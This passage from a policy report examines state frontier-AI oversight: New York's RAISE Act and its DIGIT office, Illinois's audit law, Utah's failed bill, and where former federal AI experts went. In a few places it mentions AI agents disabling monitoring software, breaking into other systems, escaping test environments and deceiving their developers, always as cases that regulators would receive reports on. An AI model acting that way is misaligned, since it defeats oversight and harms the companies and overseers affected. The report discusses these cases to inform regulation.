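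Large developers also send DIGIT the same kind of confidential summary of internal-use risks that Cal OES receives. The act requires a quarterly summary of assessments but doesn't expressly require a new assessment each quarter, although news reports often describe it that way. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends. A company can propose another schedule, but the office has to agree to it.

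As in California, incident reports and internal-use summaries are closed to the public. DIGIT may share both with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. From 2028, it will give the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and any recommendations for changing the act.

### Where New York departs from California

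| Subject | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Fees | None | Large developers pay the cost of administering the act |
| New reporting duties | The legislature has to add them | DIGIT can add some by rule |
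| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Quarterly, or another schedule DIGIT accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower protection | For certain employees | None in the act |

The largest developers will probably report incidents to both states by New York's deadline. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026), a law firm's client update, says that the criteria for a reportable incident are otherwise the same in the two states. A company that has to write a report for New York within three days has little reason to wait another twelve days before sending one to California.

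The rulemaking power may matter more in the long run. Under SB 53, Cal OES receives the information that legislators specified in 2025. If officials need something else, they have to persuade the legislature to pass another law. DIGIT can instead propose a rule, take public comments and adopt it. The RAISE Act mentions possible additions, including more information after an incident and a requirement to send safety frameworks directly to the office.

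Suppose three developers report that their agents had disabled monitoring software. The initial reports might leave out how long the monitoring was off, whether the agents had used the same method, or what each company had changed afterwards. DIGIT could make a rule requiring follow-up reports with those details. Cal OES could ask the companies for them, but SB 53 doesn't give it a general power to make such a rule.

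Any requirement DIGIT adds under this power must promote safety and transparency in keeping with the act's purpose, and the examples all concern information. Nothing in the act suggests that DIGIT could use a rule to demand access to a model or delay its release. It is less clear whether DIGIT could require developers to report break-ins that injure nobody. It could call this an additional reporting requirement, but a developer could answer that legislators deliberately chose a narrower definition of an incident.

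The fees could help the capacity last. The Department of Financial Services will divide the direct and indirect costs of administering the act among the large developers. The act doesn't specify how to calculate the shares, but if ten companies registered and the work cost $10.4 million a year, equal shares would be about $1 million each. The fees make the office easier to defend in a bad budget year, since closing it would save taxpayers little. They don't make DIGIT financially independent, because the state's budget division still has to approve appointments such as the operations post described below.

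DIGIT can also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of New York's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. Davis Polk found no such standard in May 2026. Developers using one would still have to send New York a copy of each report when they sent it to the federal government.

### A financial regulator takes on AI

Hochul proposed DIGIT in January 2026 with a remit broader than frontier AI, and the RAISE team is one part of it. The department's acting head, Kaitlin Asrow (2026), told legislators in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that DIGIT would be a central body for "digital safety and technological governance". The industry group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed the proposal as a "forward-thinking move" that would give businesses a clear and consistent framework.

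Asrow called DIGIT a "stand-alone office supported by DFS", the state's banking and insurance regulator. Under the RAISE Act, however, the office that administers the law and oversees frontier developers is part of DFS and reports to its superintendent. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the department's authority now extends to large AI developers with no connection to finance.

The best argument for this arrangement is that the department has already built a team to supervise a new technology. It adopted the country's first virtual currency regulation in 2015 but couldn't then charge virtual currency companies for supervising them. In 2023 it adopted a rule that let it do so, which it said would help it keep hiring, as reported in Mondo Visione's *New York Department Of Financial Services Superintendent Adrienne A. Harris Announces Adoption*. Asrow, who ran the virtual currency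 team before she became acting superintendent, told legislators that under her leadership the team tripled its headcount, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. DIGIT will be able to charge fees from the day the act takes effect.

The department also has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. Jones Walker contrasts this with California's choice of an emergency services agency. The department's staff are used to receiving confidential filings from large companies and following up when filings are late.

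The comparison with virtual currency is imperfect because the department licenses virtual currency companies and examines them much as it would a bank. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT neither power over AI developers, so it will mostly work from what they choose to write down.

The department's AI expertise is also poorly suited to overseeing developers. Asrow cited three pieces of AI guidance from 2024, on insurance underwriting and pricing, customer service at virtual currency companies, and cybersecurity. They help with judging how an insurer uses a model, but not much with judging whether a developer can control one. Asrow also called stability her "foremost priority" and spent far more of her testimony on insurance and fraud than on DIGIT. A superintendent dealing with a failing insurer may not have much time for an AI company's quarterly summary.

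The choice makes sense if New York mainly wants companies to file accurate documents on time. If it wants officials who can judge safety arguments, it will have to hire or borrow them.

### Money, people and registration

The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for IT systems and a team to oversee compliance with the RAISE Act, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from Finance.ua. That sum is slightly more than the federal testing centre, CAISI, receives in a year, although DIGIT reviews documents, which is cheaper than testing.

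On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director in charge of the RAISE Act. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer and the former head of compliance at Theta Lake, a Californian AI security company. He also teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. His background suits a law that depends on companies documenting their practices and following them, but he will need colleagues who know how developers train and test frontier models.

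Gilman is building on work on the law already begun by department staff who know about technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI, according to radio station WRFA's report on the governor's announcement. The state's technology office and its homeland security and emergency services division were also helping. Hochul said more full-time employees would join in the following weeks and months. The state didn't say how large the office would eventually be, and it hasn't published a headcount since.

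A job advertisement gives a better idea of what the staff will do. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) offered between $127,507 and $160,911 a year, with an extra $4,000 in and around New York City. The assistant director reports to Gilman's position and works alongside an assistant policy director. The duties include:

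- reviewing the reports and disclosures that developers file;
- managing operations staff and overseeing contractors;
- planning the budget, staffing and technology systems;
- dealing with other government bodies and preparing the annual report.

Candidates needed a bachelor's degree and ten years of relevant experience, including three in technology-related roles, though further degrees could replace some of those years. They also had to show knowledge of AI systems. The advertisement asks for strong knowledge of frontier models but doesn't mention testing them. These requirements suit an experienced project manager. The department wouldn't sponsor a visa, which excludes some foreign specialists, and the person appointed can be dismissed at any time. A future governor who disliked the RAISE Act would need the legislature to repeal it but could shrink the team without a vote.

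DIGIT opened its registration portal in November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would deal with companies that failed to do so. The department has so far explained the filing requirements through guidance. DIGIT's power to write rules takes effect only on 1 January (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026), so the office may soon expand the duties companies are preparing for. Hochul has also said the state could look into a "kill switch" for AI systems.

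### A university centre to test models

On 10 November Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. The Paypers reports that the centre will carry out its own evaluations and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The centre could supply the technical judgement that a financial regulator lacks.

The centre brings together about 80 researchers from around the state. Its interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's vice-president for research. It will use computing power from Empire AI, which has about $340 million in public funding and $160 million in private funding, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). California has only a plan for a comparable public cluster.

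Morrisett wants the centre to work on some hard technical problems. One is whether formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how software behaves, could stop AI agents from escaping the closed environments where developers test them (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). This question is closer to the old federal research agenda than anything in DIGIT's job advertisement.

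Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act doesn't give it access to unreleased models. Its researchers may therefore be unable to test a model until millions of people are using it. DIGIT's confidential files could fill part of the gap, since the office may share them with other government bodies, and a state university might count as one. But the act requires DIGIT to restrict internal-use summaries to people authorised to see them. The state will have to decide whether that includes academics, some of whom work for private universities.

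### The Attorney General's ASSET unit

Only the Attorney General, not DIGIT, can sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework or hiding an incident. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for this purpose, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). Its head, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, according to *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

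ASSET will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. It will also enforce laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. One requires chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and another bans distributing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit is part of the Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the office's internet and technology bureau.

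The unit was still recruiting lawyers in late November. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says the unit appears to be the first state enforcement team to work only on AI. Chatbot cases will compete for its lawyers' time and will often be easier to bring, because they have identifiable victims and don't require proof of what happened inside a laboratory.

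DIGIT registers developers, reads their reports, writes the rules and imposes the daily fine for failing to register. ASSET investigates suspected violations and can ask a court for larger penalties. If DIGIT noticed that a company's incident report contradicted its published framework, it could send the report to ASSET, whose lawyers would decide whether to sue.

New Yorkers elect the Attorney General separately from the governor, so a governor who wanted to go easy on AI companies couldn't order ASSET to drop a case. But ASSET depends on DIGIT for much of its information, and the act requires DIGIT only to consider forwarding reports.

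In September, James began building her own source of information by asking workers at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The portal partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower protection, but employees who fear losing their jobs may want more protection than it offers.

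James also said she would use the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil lawsuits over hacking. The law could let ASSET act when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone, even if the developer didn't have to report the incident to DIGIT.

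## How far has frontier AI oversight spread beyond California and New York?

Illinois is the third state to regulate frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these companies, but the law creates no new office to read the audit reports. A similar bill in Utah, a Republican state, failed in early 2026 after the White House opposed it. The bill's sponsor plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

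### Laws on developers and laws on uses

Many more states regulate particular uses of AI. Connecticut's SB 5, which passed with bipartisan support in May 2026, adds safeguards for AI in employment, consumer systems and platforms for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans building or deploying AI systems in order to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully, among other purposes.

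These laws may prevent a lot of harm, but only laws on frontier developers build the kind of capacity that the federal government gave up. An investigator who looks into a biased hiring tool learns how an employer used it and which applicants lost out, but she learns little about whether the company that trained the underlying model can keep it under control.

### What Illinois added

The Illinois bill had little opposition. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

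Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, covers the same companies as the California and New York laws. Like California, Illinois assigned oversight to an emergency agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Illinois took registration, fees and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports from New York. Developers must send those reports to both the agency and the Attorney General, so the lawyers who would bring a case don't have to wait for another office to forward the evidence, as New York's lawyers may have to.

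The act creates no posts and appropriates no money. The agency estimates what the law will cost to administer and divides that cost, plus any shortfall from earlier years, among the large developers. Depending on what the agency thinks it needs, this could pay for a capable technical team or for one person to file paperwork. The final law lacks two provisions of an earlier bill with the same title, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). One would have had the state's technology department review the law's definitions and standards, and the other proposed ILCompute, a public computing service similar to California's CalCompute.

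Illinois protects more whistleblowers than California does, because it also amended its general Whistleblower Act to cover any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith.

### How the Illinois audit works

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. A company that becomes large after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives companies time to fit the new duties into what they already do for California and New York.

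The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must let the auditor see all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including the full text of anything the developer published with redactions. But it can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

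The auditor then writes a report on:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency;
- any material departures from them, and how to prevent more;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the people responsible for safety have enough authority;
- the methods and information used in the audit, and any conflicts of interest.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details.

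A company's framework might promise that, before release, specialists will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. If the company skipped a model, an auditor could discover this from the test records. In California, officials might never hear about it unless an employee came forward.

The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the developer's framework is good enough. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could follow its framework exactly and still release something dangerous. He wants outside evaluators to judge how risky the models are and whether they are ready for release. The required audit also doesn't cover the act's incident-reporting requirements, so a developer could pass it without anyone checking whether it had reported every incident it should have.

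The trade association TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The objection is fair for judgements about internal controls, but checking whether a company ran a promised test is much less subjective. Illinois has no procedure for approving auditors. California will have one under SB 813, but audits there are voluntary. A developer could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring a California-approved verifier that also satisfied Illinois's independence rules, which would combine Illinois's mandatory audits with California's approval of auditors.

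### Why the Utah bill failed

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286 in the 2026 session. The version that went to the House floor, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of risks from internal use. Companies with popular chatbots would also have had to publish plans for protecting children. Employees could have sued over retaliation.

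Utah's proposed definition of a critical safety incident was broader than those in the three state laws. Theft of a model's weights would have counted even if nobody was hurt, and so would a loss of control that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents might therefore have been reportable in Utah, even without evidence that an agent had deceived its developer.

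A House committee approved the bill by eight votes to none on 27 January, but on 5 February the House "circled" it, or put it on hold. A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but gave no legal argument. Officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over about two weeks without proposing any changes, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The bill never left the House, which struck its enacting clause on 6 March, according to the bill tracker PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286*. Fiefia describes this as withdrawing the bill.

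The White House probably stopped the bill, although the House had put it on hold before the memo arrived. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about a state telling the federal government what to do on national security (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). But the bill let developers redact details that could harm national security, and its definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful federal activity, so Schultz seems to have worried more about whether a state should act in this field at all.

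Utah lawmakers also had their own doubts about regulating AI. Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which Schultz supported, passed the House 68–1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

The prospects look better for 2027. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he will enter the Senate in January (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). At a hearing in September, McCay had doubted that government involvement would improve matters. At the same hearing, Zach Boyd, the head of Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report what their models can do. KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* reports that Governor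 Spencer Cox had asked Congress for similar measures that week. Fiefia said in December that he would reintroduce his bill and that lawmakers were considering mandatory audits (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### What a Republican state would contribute

California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors and legislatures, so a Republican administration can easily dismiss their laws as partisan opposition. A Utah law would be harder to dismiss this way, and Utah officials might find it easier to be heard or hired by a Republican administration that wanted help with AI safety.

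Fiefia also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as children's safety and fraud. He therefore has less reason than most state politicians to defend state oversight of frontier AI if the federal government takes up the issue again.

Utah's H.B. 286 would not have added many staff. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286 (Buff)* (2026), the official cost estimate, put the expense at $105,000 a year plus a one-time $54,800. The yearly amount is less than the lowest salary New York advertised for one assistant director. The bill would have let the Attorney General use penalty money to hire AI safety experts, but if the state needs experts to prove a violation, it can't easily wait for that money to hire them.

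Utah already has an AI office, which legislators created in 2024 along with a "regulatory sandbox" where companies can test new products under state supervision. The office's staff have worked with AI companies, but supervising a local start-up's product is very different from judging whether OpenAI has lost control of an agent.

The fate of HB 286 also suggests that a Republican state could be an unreliable refuge when federal retreat makes one necessary, because Republican legislators may be the least willing to defy a Republican president. Cox has publicly resisted this pressure, saying that AI regulation "should be left to the states" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2026), but the bill never reached him.

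### How the states share expertise

So far, states have shared policy mostly by copying one another's legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's law closely follows California's and New York's definitions, thresholds and structure. Utah's bill used much of the same wording. An unsuccessful Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, took its name from California's law.

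| State | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Independent audit | Developers pay fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Cal OES | 15 days | Voluntary | No |
| New York | DIGIT | 72 hours | Not required | Yes |
| Illinois | Emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | Yes |
| Utah (failed bill) | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | 15 days | Not required | No |

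Copying saves legislators from drafting technical definitions and makes the laws easier for companies to accept. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that "aligned frameworks" in the three states could help create a national direction. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so developers can't easily avoid all of them. But states also copy mistakes. Illinois adopted the other two states' narrow definition of a critical safety incident, although Utah's broader draft was available by January.

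Legislators also work together through networks. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a task force on state AI policy at Future Caucus, a non-profit network of younger lawmakers. Legislators from 42 states, 203 in all, signed a letter in June 2026 opposing a federal freeze on state AI laws. These networks help members share drafts and arguments, but they don't provide states with engineers who can assess models.

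Attorneys general have a longer tradition of cooperation, often investigating large companies jointly and dividing the work. In November 2025, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general and Utah's Republican attorney general announced an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft.

None of the three state laws creates a shared technical staff. A developer whose model deceived it might have to send nearly the same report to California, New York and Illinois, and a small office in each state would try to work out what had happened. These offices may not be free to share what they learn with each other. The Illinois act allows officials to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention regulators in other states. Published audits will be easier to share because officials anywhere can read them.

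### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took over the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new governors include Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia, Rob Sand in Iowa, Amy Acton in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Democrats capture governorships in Texas and other GOP-controlled states* (2026).

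The results probably matter most in states where Democrats gained control of the governor's office and both legislative chambers, because a frontier bill could pass there without Republican votes. AP's *Democrats win full control of more state governments and the Texas House* lists Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin among them. In Texas, Republicans still control the state Senate, so a bill would need Republican votes to reach Hinojosa. Republicans sometimes support such bills, as the Illinois vote shows.

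A new governor may have other priorities. Lau and colleagues report that many candidates promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, but identify no newly elected governor or attorney general with a plan for frontier developers. The most specific promises come from Xavier Becerra in California, which already has a law, and from Fiefia in Utah.

In states that haven't passed a frontier law, the new attorneys general could still use consumer protection law against a developer that misled the public about its safety practices. That would give their lawyers some experience with these companies.

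## Did experts who left the federal government go to the states?

Few experts who left the federal government seem to have gone to the states. California and Maryland have appointed people who used to work on federal technology projects, and California has taken advice from a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. But none of the people who can be traced from the institute, later renamed CAISI, took a salaried state job overseeing frontier developers. The experts who advise California on frontier models come mostly from universities and non-profits.

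### Where nine former officials went

The table lists five people who have left federal AI posts since late 2024 and four former federal officials whose departure dates are unclear.

| Person | Federal post | Left | Known destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, AI Safety Institute | February 2025 | Anthropic, date unclear |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser, AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Stanford University; also a California adviser since September 2026 |
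| Collin Burns | Director, CAISI | April 2026 | Unknown |
| Chris Fall | Director, CAISI | July 2026 | Unknown |
| David Sacks | White House AI adviser | 2026 | The president's technology advisory council |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI policy adviser | 2026 | Unknown |
| Michael Boyce | Director, AI Corps, Department of Homeland Security | Unclear | U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit, then Maryland in June 2026 |
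| Ayushi Roy | Official at 18F, a former federal digital services team | Unclear | Chief technology officer of California, August 2026 |
| Justin Norman | Technical director for AI, Defense Innovation Unit | Unclear | A non-profit that placed him in a California department in June 2026 |

Two of the nine, Boyce and Roy, now hold state posts. Norman works inside a state department, but a non-profit employs him. One person is at an AI company, one is at a university and one sits on a federal advisory council. The other three have no known next job. Nobody in the table is known to have gone straight from a federal AI post to a state one.

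The table is far from complete. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists seven leaders of the institute as of April 2024, and only Kelly and Reich appear here. The next jobs of Elham Tabassi, Adam Russell, Mara Campbell, Mark Latonero and Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, are missing. NIST's staff page *Paul Christiano (Fed)* gives his title under the institute's old name, so it doesn't show whether he still works there. The table also leaves out the engineers who ran the tests, because their moves rarely make the news.

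These gaps probably make the states look more successful at attracting experts than they were, because governors publicise their appointments, while an engineer who joins an AI company may only update an online profile.

Kelly's move to Anthropic is the clearest case of federal expertise going to a company. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left the institute on 5 February 2025 and that, as director, she had overseen the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, an undated biography, lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments. She knows how a government gets access to a model, and Cal OES or DIGIT could have used that knowledge.

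Burns had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI before the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI. Accounts differ on why he lost the post. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring process. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post is right, the administration turned away a specialist because of his former employer. A state could then have tried to recruit him, but there is no sign that one did. The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that Fall resigned in July.

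Some departures removed little safety expertise from the government. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Sacks was stepping back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) points out that both were venture capitalists with experience in technology investment, not in evaluating models. A state that wanted to preserve testing skills would have had no reason to recruit either of them.

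Boyce's move to Maryland's state government comes closest to the idea of states as a refuge. He founded and led an AI team at the Department of Homeland Security. The Governor of Maryland's *Governor Moore Announces Senior AI Advisor for State of Maryland* describes it as the largest civilian AI team in the federal government, with 50 senior experts. Before leading that team, he wrote policy on the government's use of generative AI for Biden's 2023 order. At U.S. Digital Response, he helped state and local governments use AI to make benefits more accessible and speed up permits. GovTech's *Maryland’s New AI Leader Will Support State Deployment* (2026) dates his Maryland appointment to June 2026.

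Boyce's job in Maryland is to help the state use AI in its services, economy and workforce. He may know a lot about whether a chatbot can handle benefit claims, but his job doesn't involve judging whether a developer can control its models. The same is probably true of Roy. StateScoop's *California names former 18F official as chief technology officer* (2026) describes her as a replacement for Jonathan Porat, who announced his resignation in April. These appointments usefully keep public-sector technologists in government, but they don't replace the capacity that federal cutbacks removed.

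### Who advises California on frontier AI

California's nearest equivalent to a technical staff for SB 53 is a pair of science advisers. The California Council on Science and Technology, a non-profit set up with the legislature's backing in 1988, placed them in state departments in June 2026. CCST (2026) describes their duties:

- Michael Chen advises Cal OES on critical safety incidents, AI in cyber defence and the risks of developers' internal use of models, including sabotage by AI agents.
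- Justin Norman advises the Department of Technology on how developments in AI affect the definitions and thresholds in the state's frontier AI laws, and will contribute to its recommendations to the legislature.

Chen got the background that Cal OES needs at METR, the non-profit evaluator, rather than in federal service. At METR, he advised AI companies on their safety frameworks and helped review one developer's report on the risk of sabotage by its agents. He had dealt with CAISI as an outsider.

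METR is also connected to the federal institute through Christiano, whom the U.S. Department of Commerce credits with launching the evaluation project that later became part of METR. The federal government and California have thus both recruited from the same small community of evaluators. California could get this expertise directly from the non-profits, so it didn't need anyone to leave CAISI.

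Norman led AI work at the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon adopt commercial technology, and he remains a lieutenant colonel in the Marine Corps reserve. He has also held senior jobs at companies including Yelp and Cisco, so he may have left the unit well before 2025.

CCST employs both men and lends them to the departments under a memorandum of understanding. The arrangement is meant to keep their advice independent, and it may also protect them a little when a new governor takes office. But California has borrowed two experts without creating permanent posts, so if the programme ended, Cal OES would lose Chen and might have nobody ready to replace him.

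The four experts who advised on the September 2026 executive order are further from being state employees. They appear in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), which doesn't mention pay or hours.

| Adviser | Current role | Federal experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rob Reich | Professor at Stanford University | Senior adviser to the AI Safety Institute, appointed in April 2024 |
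| Alondra Nelson | Professor at the Institute for Advanced Study | Acting head of the White House science office in 2022 |
| Jason Goldman | Board member of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity | First White House chief digital officer, under President Barack Obama |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor at Johns Hopkins University | None listed |

Goldman left the White House when Obama's presidency ended in January 2017, and Nelson left in early 2023, so neither left because of the federal pullback in 2025. Only Reich worked for the institute whose mission the Trump administration changed, and it is unclear whether he left because of that change. California brought federal experience into its work, but three of its four advisers would have been available even if Trump had kept Biden's policies.

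The panel also had little time, since Newsom announced its members less than eight weeks before the Government Operations Agency's report was due. Professors can give good advice in that time on what a law should require, but they can't read incident reports every week while holding full-time jobs elsewhere.

Newsom's earlier expert group, which wrote the 2025 report behind SB 53, was similar. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, as the San Francisco Daily Journal reported in August (*Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief*, 2026). In November he welcomed California's new proposals on behalf of the company, which they would regulate. AI companies can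 evidently recruit the states' experts as well as the federal government's.

### Who New York and Illinois hired

New York chose its first managers for the RAISE Act from outside federal AI work. Spangler and Fox-Sowell report that Marc Gilman came to DIGIT from a private company and that Cristy Phillips was already working for the Attorney General when she took over the ASSET unit. The interim directors of the state's new research centre are academics.

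A former CAISI evaluator might not have set up DIGIT's registration system any better than a compliance lawyer would. The office will have more use for evaluators once incident reports start arriving in January.

Illinois's first chief AI officer, Kader Sakkaria, who took the post in June 2026, also came from the private sector, according to GovTech's *Illinois’ First Chief AI Officer Is From the Private Sector* (2026). He guides the state's own governance and adoption of AI, not its oversight of frontier developers.

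### What the 2025 recruitment drives achieved

Several governors tried to hire dismissed federal workers in early 2025. New York's "You're Hired" campaign advertised more than 7,000 vacancies and put up billboards in Washington's Union Station, according to the Washington Examiner's *States roll out the red carpet to bring fired federal workers*. The American Prospect reported that Maryland aimed to recruit 1,600 people despite a $3 billion budget shortfall, and that its governor ordered agencies to complete hiring within 45 days. Virginia's Republican governor also started a recruitment programme, although the 250,000 vacancies it promoted included private-sector jobs.

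Axios' *States target fired federal workers in recruitment drives* (2025) quotes the White House's reply that New York was padding its payroll with "more bureaucrats". Newsday noted that some of the campaigns only sent people to an online jobs page, so those campaigns wouldn't have added many workers.

Pennsylvania has some of the best evidence that former federal workers took state jobs. *States sense opportunity to hire laid-off federal workers* (Riese, 2025) reports that Governor Josh Shapiro ordered state agencies to treat federal experience as equal to state experience, hoping to fill nearly 6,000 posts for nurses, civil engineers and accountants. A year later the state employed 800 former federal workers. They work in law enforcement, public safety, human services, health care and other areas, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

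Civic Match, a job platform run by the non-profit Work for America, covers many states. More than 12,000 public servants uploaded CVs, and 187 displaced federal workers found state or local government jobs through it, according to PSHRA, an association for public-sector personnel managers. That is fewer than one hire for every sixty people who uploaded a CV. About 40% of the hires went into human resources or operations, and 14% into public health and human services, Smart Cities Dive reported.

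Both figures are small compared with the number of federal workers who lost or left their jobs in the first year of Trump's second term, which Route Fifty's *Job-matching platform continues to keep public servants in public service* (2026) puts at nearly 300,000. Pennsylvania's 800 alone suggests that many people reached state jobs by other routes.

None of these counts identifies any AI specialists. They may include a few, since "operations" and "other areas" can cover many jobs. But governors were mainly trying to fill existing vacancies, and in early 2025 no state had an office for overseeing frontier AI developers.

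### Why so few AI specialists moved

Timing is probably the main reason. Kelly left the AI Safety Institute almost eight months before Newsom signed SB 53. Later in February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of the roughly 3,400 staff at NIST, the institute's parent body, according to Fortune (2025). AI companies and non-profits could immediately hire an evaluator who lost her job that spring, but she would have had to wait more than a year for the advisory posts at Cal OES and the Department of Technology, or until September 2026 for DIGIT to announce its first full-time hire.

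States still have few posts for these experts to move into. In a November 2026 survey by the state chief information officers' association, described by Fox-Sowell, at least 46 states had someone in charge of their AI initiatives, but 75% of respondents named insufficient staffing as a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Most of these officials manage the state's own use of AI, while the offices that oversee AI developers are fewer and newer.

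Low pay makes recruitment harder. New York's advertised salary for an assistant director on the RAISE team is at most about $161,000, and the leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. But pay can't be the whole explanation, because federal salaries were also far below what companies paid, and the institute still attracted people such as Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI. Someone may accept lower pay to test unreleased models at the centre of government, but not to review documents in a state office.

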